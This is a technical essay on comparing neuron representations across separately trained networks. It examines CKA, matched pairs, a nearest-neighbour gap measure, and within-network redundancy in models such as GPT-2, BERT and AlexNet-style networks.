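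$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

The numerator adds up the squared dot products of every neuron in one layer with every neuron in the other. If the columns are also scaled to length 1, these dot products are correlations, and the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\overline{r_{AB}^2}}{\sqrt{\overline{r_{AA}^2}\;\;\overline{r_{BB}^2}}}$$

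Linear CKA on standardised neurons divides the mean squared correlation over all cross-model pairs by the geometric mean of the same quantity within each network, self-pairs included. This ratio is at most 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a dot product to the product of the two lengths, so it cannot show that cross-model pairs are more alike. A CKA of 0.95 between two seeds is therefore no evidence for the hypothesis, even if it suggests that the layers are alike. Kornblith and colleagues centred the columns without scaling them to equal length, so in their version neurons with more variable activations count for more.

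Self-pairs can lower the score a good deal, because a self-pair always has a correlation of 1 and appears only in the denominator. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* for brain recordings, which capture only a small part of a large population of neurons. Their formula for the error depends on the number of recorded neurons and on the population's dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions in which its activity varies. With 200 neurons recorded from each of two perfectly aligned populations of dimensionality 300, the formula predicts a score of about 0.40 instead of 1.

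Chun and colleagues' estimator excludes self-pairs, so the ratio can exceed 1. Suppose the mean squared correlation between different neurons in a 4,096-neuron layer is 0.0005. If the other network is an exact copy and its neurons are treated as different neurons, the cross-model mean is about 0.00074 and the ratio is about 1.5. A difference of 0.00024 can be large relative to the averages, though tiny on the scale of correlations.

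But an excess of this kind would not show that the two networks share any neurons. Suppose a layer has four uncorrelated neurons with equal variance. In a permuted copy, which has the same neurons in a different order, each original neuron has a correlation of 1 with one neuron and 0 with the other three. The mean correlation and the mean squared correlation are both 0.25. In a rotated copy, each neuron is half the sum of three original neurons minus half of the fourth, with a different neuron subtracted each time. These four neurons are also uncorrelated with one another. Each original neuron has a correlation of 0.5 with three of them and −0.5 with the other, so both means are again 0.25.

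| | Permuted copy | Rotated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cross-model correlation | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mean squared cross-model correlation | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Linear CKA with the original | 1 | 1 |
| Best match of each original neuron | 1 | 0.5 |

Only the permuted copy contains the original neurons, but the averages are identical. The mean squared correlation is $1/n$ for every rotation of an uncorrelated layer of $n$ neurons, because the cross-model correlations are the entries of the rotation matrix $R$, and the squares in each row add up to 1. The mean raw correlation depends on the rotation but never exceeds $1/n$. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a neuron's best match after a random rotation would have a correlation of only about 0.06, compared with 1 in the permuted copy.

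*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) illustrated the difference with the 64 filters in the first layer of AlexNet, an early image network. Many of these filters visibly detect edges. A random rotation removed almost all trace of this, yet CKA treats the original and rotated filters as equivalent. To find out whether individual neurons recur, a researcher has to select pairs of neurons before averaging.

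### One-to-one matched pairs

One-to-one matching does this by looking for the best possible alignment of the two networks. If $\pi$ assigns a different neuron of B to each neuron of A, the matched similarity is

$$M_{AB}=\max_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(a_i,b_{\pi(i)})$$

There are far too many assignments to try them all, but standard algorithms find the best one efficiently. For layers of different sizes, Khosla and Williams use soft matching, which lets a neuron divide its weight among several partners. They write the score as

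$$\max_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,r(a_i,b_j)$$

where the weights $P_{ij}$ are not negative, each row adds up to $1/n_A$ and each column to $1/n_B$. For layers of equal size the result is the same as $M_{AB}$. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, set this score beside linear CKA and Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation that brings two layers closest together. CKA and Procrustes alignment both ignore rotations, while soft matching ignores only the numbering of the neurons.

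Comparing matched cross-model pairs with random within-model pairs is not a fair test of the hypothesis, because the matching favors the cross-model pairs. The similarity averaged over every possible assignment $\pi$ is the all-pairs mean $c$, and the best assignment cannot be worse than the average one. $M_{AB}$ is therefore at least $c$, and almost always well above it. As long as $c$ and $w$ are close, matched cross-model pairs will beat random within-model pairs. For example, if matched cross-model pairs had an average correlation of 0.2 and random within-model pairs averaged 0.02, the difference would not be strong support for the hypothesis.

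The same thing happens inside a single network. If we divide its neurons into two random halves and match one half to the other, the matched pairs will be more similar than random pairs from that network, even though both sets of pairs are within-model.

This effect grows with the number of candidates. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) shows that, even among unrelated variables, the largest sample correlation between one variable and any of the others rises with the number of variables. As a rough illustration, suppose the correlations between a neuron and all the others are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0.02 and standard deviation 0.05. The highest of 4,096 draws then averages about 0.20, ten times the average for random pairs, even though the neuron has no true counterpart.

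A fair comparison uses the same rule on both sides. Within network A, this means finding

$$M_{AA}=\max_{\pi(i)\ne i}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(a_i,a_{\pi(i)})$$

and within network B the corresponding $M_{BB}$. The matched-pairs reading of the hypothesis is then that $M_{AB}$ is greater than the average of $M_{AA}$ and $M_{BB}$.

This reading suits someone who wants to merge two networks or translate one into the other neuron by neuron. It is less suited to finding where a neuron's closest counterpart lies, because the result also depends on how many copies of each role a network has. Li and colleagues gave the example of one network that uses six filters for human faces and another that uses five. One-to-one matching can pair five of the six well, but the sixth gets an almost unrelated partner, even though the other network has several filters that resemble it.

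### Nearest neighbours and the gap D

The reading closest to the original question lets each neuron choose its most similar partner in either network. For a neuron $i$ of network A, the gap is its best cross-model similarity minus its best within-model similarity:

$$d_i=\max_{j}\,r(a_i,b_j)-\max_{k\ne i}\,r(a_i,a_k)$$

The nearest-neighbour gap $D$ is the average of $d_i$ over all neurons. The averages over A's and B's neurons are $D_A$ and $D_B$, and $D$ is their mean when the networks are the same size. A positive $D$ supports the hypothesis.

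The words "more often" in the hypothesis strictly refer to the share of neurons with a positive gap. That share can exceed one half even when the average gap is negative. If three neurons have gaps of +0.05 and a fourth has a gap of −0.5, three quarters of the neurons have their nearest neighbour in the other network, but the average gap is about −0.09. A few near-exact duplicates could produce this pattern in a real network, so both numbers are worth reporting.

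$D$ has a natural zero because it takes the maximum similarity over the same number of neurons in each network. Suppose training worked like drawing every neuron in both networks independently from one large population of possible neurons. If we compare one neuron of A with $m$ other neurons of A and with $m$ neurons of B, both sets of similarities come from $m$ independent draws from the same population, so their maximums have the same distribution. The expected gap is therefore zero for each neuron, and so is the expected average gap, even though the gaps of different neurons are not independent. This holds for any measure of similarity, regardless of how similar typical neurons are.

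Real training does not draw neurons independently, and $D$ measures the effect of this dependence. Spreading neurons over different roles raises $D$ above zero, while redundancy and shared quirks lower it below zero.

Statisticians have used nearest neighbours in a similar way since the 1980s to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. They pool the samples and count how many points have their nearest neighbours in their own sample. *Permutation tests in the two-sample problem for functional data* (2016) explains that the count has a known distribution if there is no difference, because the same random mechanism then generated all the points and their labels are arbitrary. According to *Sequential change-point detection based on nearest neighbors* (2016), statisticians using the classic tests conclude that the distributions differ if points have too few neighbours in the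 other sample. The hypothesis about neurons instead predicts more neighbours in the other network than chance would give.

Such an excess does occur in other fields. *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) examined nearest neighbours among equal numbers of real and generated images. If the two distributions match, about 50 percent of images have their nearest neighbour in their own set. The figure falls to 0 if the generator has memorised every real image and reproduces it exactly. The equivalent for neurons is a network without duplicates compared with its exact copy. Generated images that clump around a few types mostly have other generated images as nearest neighbours, much as redundant neurons have neighbours in their own network.

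Xu and colleagues also recommend looking at the two sets separately. When generated images clump, the nearest neighbours of real images are often generated, and so are those of generated images. $D_A$ and $D_B$ can differ for the same reason. Suppose network A has four neurons with different roles, and network B has four neurons that all share one of those roles. The neuron in A with that role has a closer match in B than in A, but B's neurons match each other as closely as they match anything in A.

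**Equal pools.** The argument for the zero point requires the same number of candidates in both networks. In two networks of $n$ neurons each, a neuron has $n$ candidates in the other network but $n-1$ in its own. If the neurons are drawn independently, its nearest neighbour is in the other network with probability $n/(2n-1)$. This is 57 percent for four neurons and 50.006 percent for 4,096, so the excess over 50 percent is negligible at realistic sizes. Dropping one randomly chosen candidate from the other network removes it.

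Larger differences are a problem. Khosla and Williams constructed two three-neuron networks that have nothing in common, and a six-neuron network that contains the neurons of both. By the nearest-neighbour score, each small network matches the large one perfectly, which could suggest that the small networks also match each other. Soft matching gives each small network a score of only 0.5 against the large one. A researcher who searched four other seeds at once would create a similar bias in $D$. In the normal-distribution example, the best of 16,384 candidates averages about 0.02 more than the best of 4,096, so the larger search alone would make $D$ positive. Unequal sample sizes cause the same problem in two-sample tests, and *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) describes a version that draws a subsample from the larger sample.

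### Examples with four neurons

A few invented networks show how the readings differ. Each network has four neurons, and each neuron has one role, labeled with a number. Two neurons have a correlation of 0.9 if they have the same role and 0.1 if they don't, whether or not they are in the same network.

The first example is the situation the hypothesis describes. Network A has roles 1, 2, 3 and 4, and network B has roles 1, 2, 3 and 5. Neither network has duplicates, so every neuron's best within-model correlation is 0.1. Three of A's neurons each have a counterpart in B with a correlation of 0.9, and the fourth has a best match of 0.1. The best cross-model correlations average 0.7, so $D=0.7-0.1=+0.6$.

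Now let both networks have roles 1, 1, 2 and 2. Every neuron has a duplicate in its own network and two counterparts in the other, all with similarity 0.9, so $D=0$. The networks share all their roles, but a neuron's counterparts are no more similar to it than its duplicate is.

If A has roles 1, 1, 2 and 2 and B has roles 1, 1, 3 and 3, every neuron of A still has a duplicate at 0.9. Only A's two neurons with role 1 have a counterpart in B, so the best cross-model correlations average 0.5. The gap is $0.5-0.9=-0.4$ for A's neurons and, by symmetry, for B's.

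The matched-pairs reading gives the same numbers in these three cases, but it differs when A has roles 1, 1, 1 and 2 and B has roles 1, 2, 2 and 2. Every neuron has a counterpart in the other network, and one neuron in each network has no duplicate within its own network, so $D=0.9-0.7=+0.2$. One-to-one matching can pair only two of the four neurons in each network with a neuron of the same role. It scores 0.5 both across and within networks, so the matched-pairs difference is 0.

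| Roles in A | Roles in B | All pairs: $c-w$ | Matched pairs: cross-model minus within-model | Nearest neighbours: $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | +0.15 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | +0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 3, 3 | −0.07 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2, 2 | −0.10 | 0 | +0.2 |

For the last pair of networks, the three readings give a negative value, zero and a positive value. The positive all-pairs values in the first two rows are possible only because the networks are so small. With four neurons, the ceiling $(1-w)/n$ is around 0.2, about a thousand times higher than with 4,096.

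### A positive gap without counterparts

In these examples each neuron has one role, so a positive $D$ means that some neurons have true counterparts in the other network. This doesn't follow when neurons mix several features. Suppose network A has three neurons, which respond to features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6, while the three neurons in network B respond to features 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 1. If the features are independent and equally strong, neurons in the same network have a correlation of 0. Every neuron shares one of its two features with a neuron in the other network, which gives a correlation of 0.5. $D$ is therefore +0.5, although no neuron has the same role as any neuron in the other network. The rotated copy of the four uncorrelated neurons also has a $D$ of +0.5.

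*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) uses a similar shifted grouping to explain why matching scores underestimate how many features two networks share. It also shows that the correlation between a neuron with a single feature and a neuron that mixes $k$ features equally is $1/\sqrt{k}$, or about 0.58 for three features. In the paper's experiments, small networks had to represent 64 features with 8, 16 or 32 neurons, and two seeds arranged the same features differently. When neurons in the two networks were compared by how they mixed the shared features, almost every neuron's best match was below 0.5.

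A positive $D$ therefore shows that a neuron is usually more similar to its best match in the other network than to any other neuron in its own. To show that the other network contains the same neuron, the best cross-model similarity must also be clearly higher than it would be with a rotated copy of the other network.

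## Similar neurons inside one network

If trained networks contain many near-copies of their own neurons, a match in another network must be very close for the nearest-neighbour gap $D$ to be positive. Researchers have measured this redundancy since at least 2019, but several of the best-known figures are not counts of similar neuron pairs.

### Near-duplicates in GPT-2

The most common type of universal neuron that Gurnee and colleagues examined responds to a single token. These neurons are mostly in the first two layers, and many have several near-duplicates in the same network. The letter neurons are a special case. The duplicates can differ in detail. For example, some neurons for the token "an" differed in how they responded to it as a whole word, at the start of a word ("anagram") and in the middle of one ("gigantism").

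Gurnee and colleagues also counted 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. This count is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right. A neuron's activation at the marker can't depend on the text that follows, so it is the same for every text. Two neurons that fire only at the marker would have a correlation of 1 even if they added unrelated vectors to the output.

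A search for exact copies compared each neuron with the others in the same model, finding the closest match for its input weights and the closest match for its output weights. Very few neurons were duplicates. But these closest matches were much more similar for universal neurons than for the rest, and more similar in GPT2-small, which also had the largest share of universal neurons.

This complicates the hypothesis, because the universal neurons, which have close matches in other networks, often had near-duplicates in their own. Their similarity is therefore high both across networks and within one, and it is unclear which is higher. Gurnee and colleagues found the duplicates while inspecting universal neurons, so they could have missed some among the others, but the weight comparison covered all neurons and supports the same conclusion. The weight comparison doesn't give a value for $D$,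 because a cosine between weights and a correlation between activations are on different scales.

### Counting correlated pairs

In an older paper, *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020), Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues reported much more redundancy, covering 85 percent of the neurons in BERT and 92 percent of those in XLNet, two early language models. Their "neurons" were not MLP neurons but the 768 entries of the running vector at each of 13 depths, 9,984 in total. They grouped entries by absolute correlation, kept one random entry from each group and trained simple classifiers on the rest of the reduced set. In BERT, average accuracy over eleven language tasks was 88.2 percent with the reduced set and 88.3 percent with all entries.

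The 85 percent figure comes from a loose threshold: the procedure merged groups if the average absolute correlation between them was above about 0.3. With a threshold of 0.9, it removed less than a third of BERT's entries on tasks that label single words. The XLNet figure is an average over only the four word-labelling tasks. Over all eleven tasks, the counts in the appendix give about 85 percent, the same as for BERT.

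On the word-labelling tasks, the loose standard left about 790 groups in BERT and 830 in XLNet. Both numbers are close to 768, the number of entries in the running vector. Each layer only adds to this vector, so an entry after one layer resembles the same entry after the next. Grouping the 13 recordings of each entry would leave 768 groups. Much of the reported redundancy may therefore come from recording the same entries 13 times.

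Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, ran a set of yes/no questions through Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B and measured correlations between MLP neurons within the first, middle and last layers. Phi-2 had 907,352 pairs with an absolute correlation above 0.8, about 0.6 percent of all the pairs in those layers. Llama-2-7B had 21,644, or about 0.01 percent.

These pair counts don't determine how many neurons have a close neighbour. A group of 209 neurons that all correlate with one another contains about 21,700 pairs, so fewer than 1 percent of Llama's 33,024 neurons could account for its total. The same total could also come from most neurons having one or two partners each, which would give a very different $D$.

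Phi-2's higher count may partly come from neurons that do almost nothing. About 2,200 neurons in its first layer stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 on every input, while Llama had almost none. Correlation ignores scale, so tiny fluctuations count as much as strong responses, and these neurons form 2.4 million pairs that could add to the count. Anyone measuring $D$ should report such neurons separately. Small changes to the network also affect the counts. When Singh and Sajjad stored the weights with 8 bits instead of 16, Phi-2's count fell by 17 percent and Llama's rose by 11 percent.

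### Redundancy without twins

A neuron can be redundant even if no other neuron resembles it. Suppose its activation is the sum of the activations of 16 other neurons, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Those 16 predict it perfectly, but its correlation with each of them is only 0.25.

*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) used this broader sense of redundancy. They trained image networks at a quarter, half, one, two and four times their normal width and counted how many independent directions they needed to capture 95 percent of the variation in a layer's activations. They subtracted this count from the number of units in the layer to get the number of redundant units, so a layer with 100 units and 40 such directions has 60 redundant units. In almost every set of networks, doubling the width more than doubled the number of redundant units. This happens whenever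 the number of directions grows by less than a factor of two, so it can reflect only a small increase in the redundant share. If doubling the example layer to 200 units raised the number of directions to 70, the redundant share would rise only from 60 to 65 percent.

Casper and colleagues also looked at correlations between pairs of units in two sets of AlexNets that differed only in the spread of their initial weights. In one set, wider networks had much more strongly correlated units, while in the other the correlations hardly rose with width. The spread of the initial weights could therefore change $D$, even with the same data and design.

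More recently, *CORP* (2026) found that the 3,072 neurons in the first MLP layer of DeiT-Base, an image transformer, had an effective rank of about 164, which means roughly that their activity varied in 164 independent directions. The rank can be this low without any neurons being duplicates. If 3,072 equally active neurons pointed in random directions within 164 dimensions, a typical pair would have a correlation of about 0.08 in magnitude, and a neuron's correlation with its nearest neighbour would be between 0.25 and 0.3. The rank is also low partly because fewer than a fifth of the neurons in the early layers account for most of the activity.

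In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) use "clone" to mean a group of neurons that carries nearly the same information as its whole layer. They took image classifiers with 512 or 1,024 neurons in the last hidden layer, kept a random subset of those neurons and switched off the rest without retraining. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, about 100 of the 512 neurons were enough to classify the training images almost perfectly. A subset of this size also predicted the activations of the whole layer almost exactly, with small, uncorrelated errors. The layer contains about five such clones, but a neuron in one clone need not have a counterpart in another, so finding clones doesn't show that the layer contains twin neurons.

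These clones appeared only in networks trained with weight decay until they made no errors on the training data. In a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, training error stayed at about 8 percent, and Doimo and colleagues found no clones even with 8,192 neurons in the last layer. Language models rarely get near zero error on their training text because the next word is often uncertain. If the same condition applies to them, they should not have clones of this kind.

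### Neurons that a network can do without

Engineers often shrink networks by deleting neurons, which is called pruning. Casper and colleagues showed that a neuron being prunable does not imply that another neuron does the same job, or vice versa. They started with a narrow network whose last hidden layer has activations $u$ and output weights $\theta$, and built three networks with twice as many neurons that compute exactly the same function as the original. In the table, $v$ stands for activations unrelated to $u$, and $b$ is a large constant.

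| Activations | Output weights | Do the neurons of $u$ have twins? | Can one delete half the neurons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ and $u$ | $\theta$ and $0$ | Yes | Yes |
| $u$ and $v$ | $\theta$ and $0$ | No | Yes |
| $u$ and $u$ | $\tfrac12(\theta+b)$ and $\tfrac12(\theta-b)$ | Yes | No |

In the last network, two twins could have output weights of 5.5 and −4.5, which add up to 1. Deleting either twin would ruin the output, but one could still remove a twin by adding its output weight to the other's. The network therefore has a spare neuron that ordinary pruning would not find.

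Most of a network can be unnecessary for a single task, but this is little evidence of whether the network contains twins. Dalvi and colleagues detected whether two questions had the same meaning with 90.8 percent accuracy using 10 of BERT's 9,984 entries, compared with 91.2 percent using all of them. They describe the other entries as redundant or irrelevant, without separating the two. Many of those entries carry information about the task, since the 768 entries of either of the last two layers were enough for about 91 percent accuracy.

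*Supernodes and Halos* (2026) uses correlation to choose which neurons to prune from language models, but it correlates the neurons' estimated contributions to the loss instead of their activations. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two neurons' contributions, the redundancy score is

$$\mathrm{Red}=-\tfrac12\ln\!\left(1-\max(\rho,0)^2\right)$$

The score is 0.14 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.83 for a correlation of 0.9. Negative correlations count as zero, because a neuron that pushes the loss in the opposite direction can't replace the other. The method protects the neurons that matter most to the loss and treats others as safer to remove if their contributions can be predicted from those of the protected neurons.

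Neurons can also replace one another without being copies. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examined six neurons that together handle the word "an" before a vowel. The experiment switched off all other MLP neurons in the same six layers, except some that are always active, and tested all 64 on/off combinations of the six. Removing any single one barely changed the model's predictions. The neurons contributed unequally, and the paper describes their contributions as partly redundant votes. A search for highly correlated activations could miss such a group. The experiment shows only that the six can replace one another when most other MLP neurons in those layers are switched off.

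The share of neurons one can prune from a network is therefore a poor guide to how similar its neurons are.

### Why a network might contain duplicates

Gurnee and colleagues list five possible explanations: weight decay, dropout, leftovers from earlier in training, agreement on common features only, and averaging of independent errors.

**Weight decay** penalises the sum of squared weights during training. If a neuron's input weights, including its constant, have a squared length of 1 and its output vector has length 2, its penalty is $1+4=5$. Two copies that each have an output vector of length 1 produce the same total output with a penalty of $2\times(1+1)=4$, so weight decay seems to favour copying.

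But a single neuron can do equally well if $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying its input weights by $\sqrt2$ and dividing its output vector by $\sqrt2$ leaves the function unchanged and lowers the penalty to $2+2=4$. More generally, one can replace any ReLU neuron with $k$ copies whose input and output weights are all divided by $\sqrt k$:

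$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{w_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt k}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{w_{\text{in}}\cdot x+b}{\sqrt k}\right)=w_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x+b)$$

Each copy has $1/k$ of the original penalty, so the total penalty is the same for any number of copies. Weight decay alone therefore neither encourages nor discourages duplicate neurons in a ReLU network.

GPT-2 uses GELU instead, a smooth relative of ReLU. It is $\sigma(z)=z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The same $k$ copies now compute $z\,\Phi(z/\sqrt k)$, which has a softer bend. With two copies, the output at $z=-2$ changes from −0.05 to −0.16, and the output at $z=2$ from 1.95 to 1.84. Exact copies have to keep the original input weights and divide only the output vector among themselves. If the squared lengths of the input and output weights are $A$ and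 $B$, the penalty is

$$kA+\frac{B}{k}$$

Two copies have a smaller weight decay penalty than one only if $B$ is more than twice $A$. Weight decay can therefore favour duplicating GELU neurons with large output weights. This effect is probably small, because GELU is almost the same as ReLU away from zero, where a single neuron can lower its penalty by scaling its output weights down and its input weights up.

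Weight decay discourages duplicates among the gated neurons used in many newer models. With a ReLU gate, a neuron's output depends on three sets of weights multiplied together, so to produce the same output, $k$ copies must each have their weights divided by $k^{1/3}$. This multiplies the total penalty by $k^{1/3}$, a 26 percent increase for two copies. Other things being equal, gated models should have fewer duplicates than models like GPT-2. Singh and Sajjad's counts fit this, since Llama is gated and Phi-2 is not, but the two models differ in many other ways.

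Dropout that switches off random neurons during training makes backup copies useful. The GPT-2 models instead applied dropout to the combined output of each MLP layer. Deleting an entry of that output deletes every neuron's contribution to it, so a copy in the same layer offers no protection. GPT2-small and GPT2-medium also had the same dropout rate, 0.1, but different amounts of weight similarity. In the image networks of Casper and colleagues, neither dropout nor weight decay had much effect on how redundancy grew with width.

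Some duplicates could be neurons that were useful earlier in training but no longer are. Weight decay should gradually shrink the weights of such neurons, because keeping them large would no longer reduce the loss. Universal neurons often have duplicates but typically have large weights, so this explanation fits them poorly. It may fit the nearly silent neurons in Phi-2.

The neurons for "an" suggest that some apparent duplicates divide the uses of a token between them. Others may agree on common features and differ only on features too rare to affect the correlation. Such neurons have different roles, so their correlation overstates within-model similarity. The same can happen with cross-model pairs, so it is unclear whether this raises or lowers $D$.

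Gurnee and colleagues favour averaging and the previous explanation, because the duplicates' weights are rarely identical. They also suspect that the effect is fairly small for the whole network.

Averaging has a direct consequence for the hypothesis. Suppose each neuron's activation is a shared signal with variance $S$ plus an error with variance $N$, and the errors of two neurons in the same network have a correlation of $\rho$. If another network has neurons for the same signal with unrelated errors, the correlations are

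$$r_{\text{within}}=\frac{S+\rho N}{S+N}\qquad\text{and}\qquad r_{\text{cross}}=\frac{S}{S+N}$$

With $S=0.8$, $N=0.2$ and independent errors, both correlations are 0.8 and the gap is zero. But neurons in one network share earlier layers, so their errors are probably related. If $\rho=0.5$, the within-model correlation rises to 0.9 and the gap is −0.1. The nearest neighbour of a neuron in such a group would then usually be in the same network, even if the other network has learned exactly the same feature.

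## An image-network experiment that measured both kinds of pair

In 2015, Li and colleagues correlated the neurons of four separately trained image networks, both within each network and between networks. They reported nearest neighbours only for pairs from different networks, so the within-network half of the nearest-neighbour gap $D$ is missing.

Li and colleagues trained the four networks to classify ImageNet photographs, starting each from different random weights. The networks had almost the same design as AlexNet, with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected ones. Their top-ranked label was correct for 58.65 to 58.84 percent of the validation images. Li and colleagues ran the whole validation set through each network and correlated the activations of neurons in the same layer. A convolutional neuron has one activation for each position in the image,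 3,025 per image in conv1, and they treated each position as a separate data point.

Correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, which differed a lot between networks. In conv2, the first network's most active neuron for horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8, while similar neurons in two of the other networks averaged about 27.

### Best matches in the other network

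Li and colleagues took each neuron in one network, Net1, and looked for the most similar neuron in another, Net2. They also computed the best one-to-one matching. The averages below come from the notebook they published with their code.

| Layer | Neurons | Mean best match in Net2 | Mean one-to-one match | Neurons with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 37% |
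| conv3 | 384 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 75% |

The third column gives the cross-model term of the gap for Net1's neurons. The gap is positive in conv1 only if their best matches within Net1 have an average correlation below 0.70, and in conv4 only if that average is below 0.37. The paper doesn't report these within-model averages, though it shows conv1's within-model correlations as a greyscale image and uses those of all five convolutional layers for clustering.

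Matches weakened with depth, apart from a small recovery in conv5. (In the paper's text, Li and colleagues describe conv1 and conv5 as the best-matched layers, but conv2 and conv3 have higher averages than conv5.) Even in conv1, the best matches ranged from almost 1 down to about 0.3. Li and colleagues concluded that networks reliably learn some features, while others appear in one network and not in another. But a neuron without a good match in Net2 may not have one in Net1 either, so the weak matches in conv4 are not evidence against the hypothesis.

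The two matching rules gave the same partner for 73 percent of conv1 neurons and for 58 to 64 percent of neurons in the other layers. For the conv1 neurons whose partner changed under one-to-one matching, the correlation was about 0.15 lower on average.

Li and colleagues checked the matches with mutual information, using 60,000 random samples of activations and bins that each held 5 percent of the values. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in conv1 stayed the same. This supports the strongest matches, but it does not show whether mutual information would find the same partners for neurons with weak matches.

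The experiment also had no random-rotation baseline. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) used one for newer image networks in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*. They matched neurons one to one between two seeds, then rotated one network's activations at random and matched again. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, layer scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.72 before the rotation and from 0.15 to 0.58 after it. The original score was three times the rotated one in some layers and about 10 percent higher in others. A correlation of 0.5 can therefore be strong evidence of a shared neuron in one layer and almost none in another. Kapoor and colleagues did not look for nearest neighbours within a network.

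### Predicting a neuron from several others

A neuron without a single good match may still correspond to a combination of neurons. To test this, Li and colleagues predicted each activation $b_j$ in Net2 from a weighted sum of the activations $a_i$ in Net1, with a penalty on the size of the weights:

$$\min_W\;\sum_j\Big\lVert b_j-\sum_i W_{ij}\,a_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i,j}|W_{ij}|$$

This kind of penalty, known as L1 or LASSO, pushes most weights to zero. With the penalty Li and colleagues chose for each layer, predicting each neuron took an average of 4.7 Net1 neurons in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2. They inferred that single neurons represent some features in these layers, while small groups of neurons represent others.

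The small numbers are less impressive given the errors. Under the heaviest penalties the error was close to 0.5 in every layer, presumably because nearly all weights were zero and the model predicted nothing. Relative to that baseline, the sparse model explained about 53 percent of the variation in conv1 (an error of 0.235) and only about 22 percent in conv2 (0.392). The best single match in conv2 should explain at least $0.556^2\approx 31$ percent on average. A weighted sum with no penalty can't do worse than its best single term, but the unpenalized model explained only about 26 percent, so the fitting had probably not finished. The figure of 2.5 neurons is therefore weak evidence of how Net2 represents those features. For conv3 to conv5 the predictions were poor even without a penalty, and Li and colleagues did not interpret them.

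### A clustering that ignored within-model pairs

The next analysis seems to support the hypothesis. Li and colleagues arranged the conv1 neurons of both networks in a tree by repeatedly joining the two most strongly linked neurons or groups. Most of the first joins paired one neuron from Net1 with one from Net2. But the links came from this matrix:

$$B=\begin{bmatrix} I & W\\ W^{\top} & I\end{bmatrix}$$

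The two blocks marked $I$ are for pairs within Net1 and within Net2. They contain ones on the diagonal, where each neuron is paired with itself, and zeros elsewhere. The algorithm ignores the diagonal and starts with the largest remaining number. The notebook's code builds the same matrix from the absolute values of the weights, so every within-model pair has a link of exactly zero and every cross-model pair has a link of zero or more. As long as any positive link remains, two single neurons from the same network can't be the next to join.

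For example, suppose $p$ and $p'$ are near-duplicates in Net1 with a correlation of 0.95, and both help to predict neuron $q$ of Net2, with weights of 0.5 and 0.4. The matrix has 0.5 for $p$ and $q$, 0.4 for $p'$ and $q$, and 0 for $p$ and $p'$. The algorithm joins $p$ with $q$ first. It then adds $p'$ to the group with an average link of $(0+0.4)/2=0.2$, although $p'$ is the closest neuron to $p$ in either network. The penalty can make this worse by putting nearly all the weight on one of two near-duplicates and leaving the other with no link to $q$.

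The tree is still useful for its original purpose, finding small groups in one network that predict small groups in the other, but it provides no evidence about which kind of pair is more similar.

### Clusters based on all the correlations

A second clustering, in the paper's supplement, did include both kinds of pair. It used the combined correlation matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix} C_{AA} & C_{AB}\\ C_{AB}^{\top} & C_{BB}\end{bmatrix}$$

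where $C_{AA}$ and $C_{BB}$ hold the correlations within each network and $C_{AB}$ those between them. Spectral clustering treats neurons as points joined by links, here as strong as their correlation, and divides them where the links are weak. Li and colleagues started with 40 clusters in conv1 and 100 in each later layer, and then split the large ones further.

For each cluster, they plotted the average similarity between the networks and the average similarity within them. This would nearly test the hypothesis, but their formula for within-net similarity includes every neuron's correlation with itself. Suppose a cluster has three neurons from each network, and all pairs of different neurons have a correlation of 0.5. The between-net average is then 0.5, but the within-net average is $(3\times1+6\times0.5)/9\approx0.67$, because three of the nine entries pair a neuron with itself.

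With this formula, the result can never favour the hypothesis. The squared-distance argument about the average over all pairs also applies to each cluster, so with self-pairs included, the between-net similarity can't exceed the within-net similarity, even if one network is an exact copy of the other. The notebook has no code for this plot, and the actual calculation may have left out the self-pairs. If it did, the comparison could test the hypothesis, because in clusters this small the between-net average can then be noticeably higher than the within-net average.

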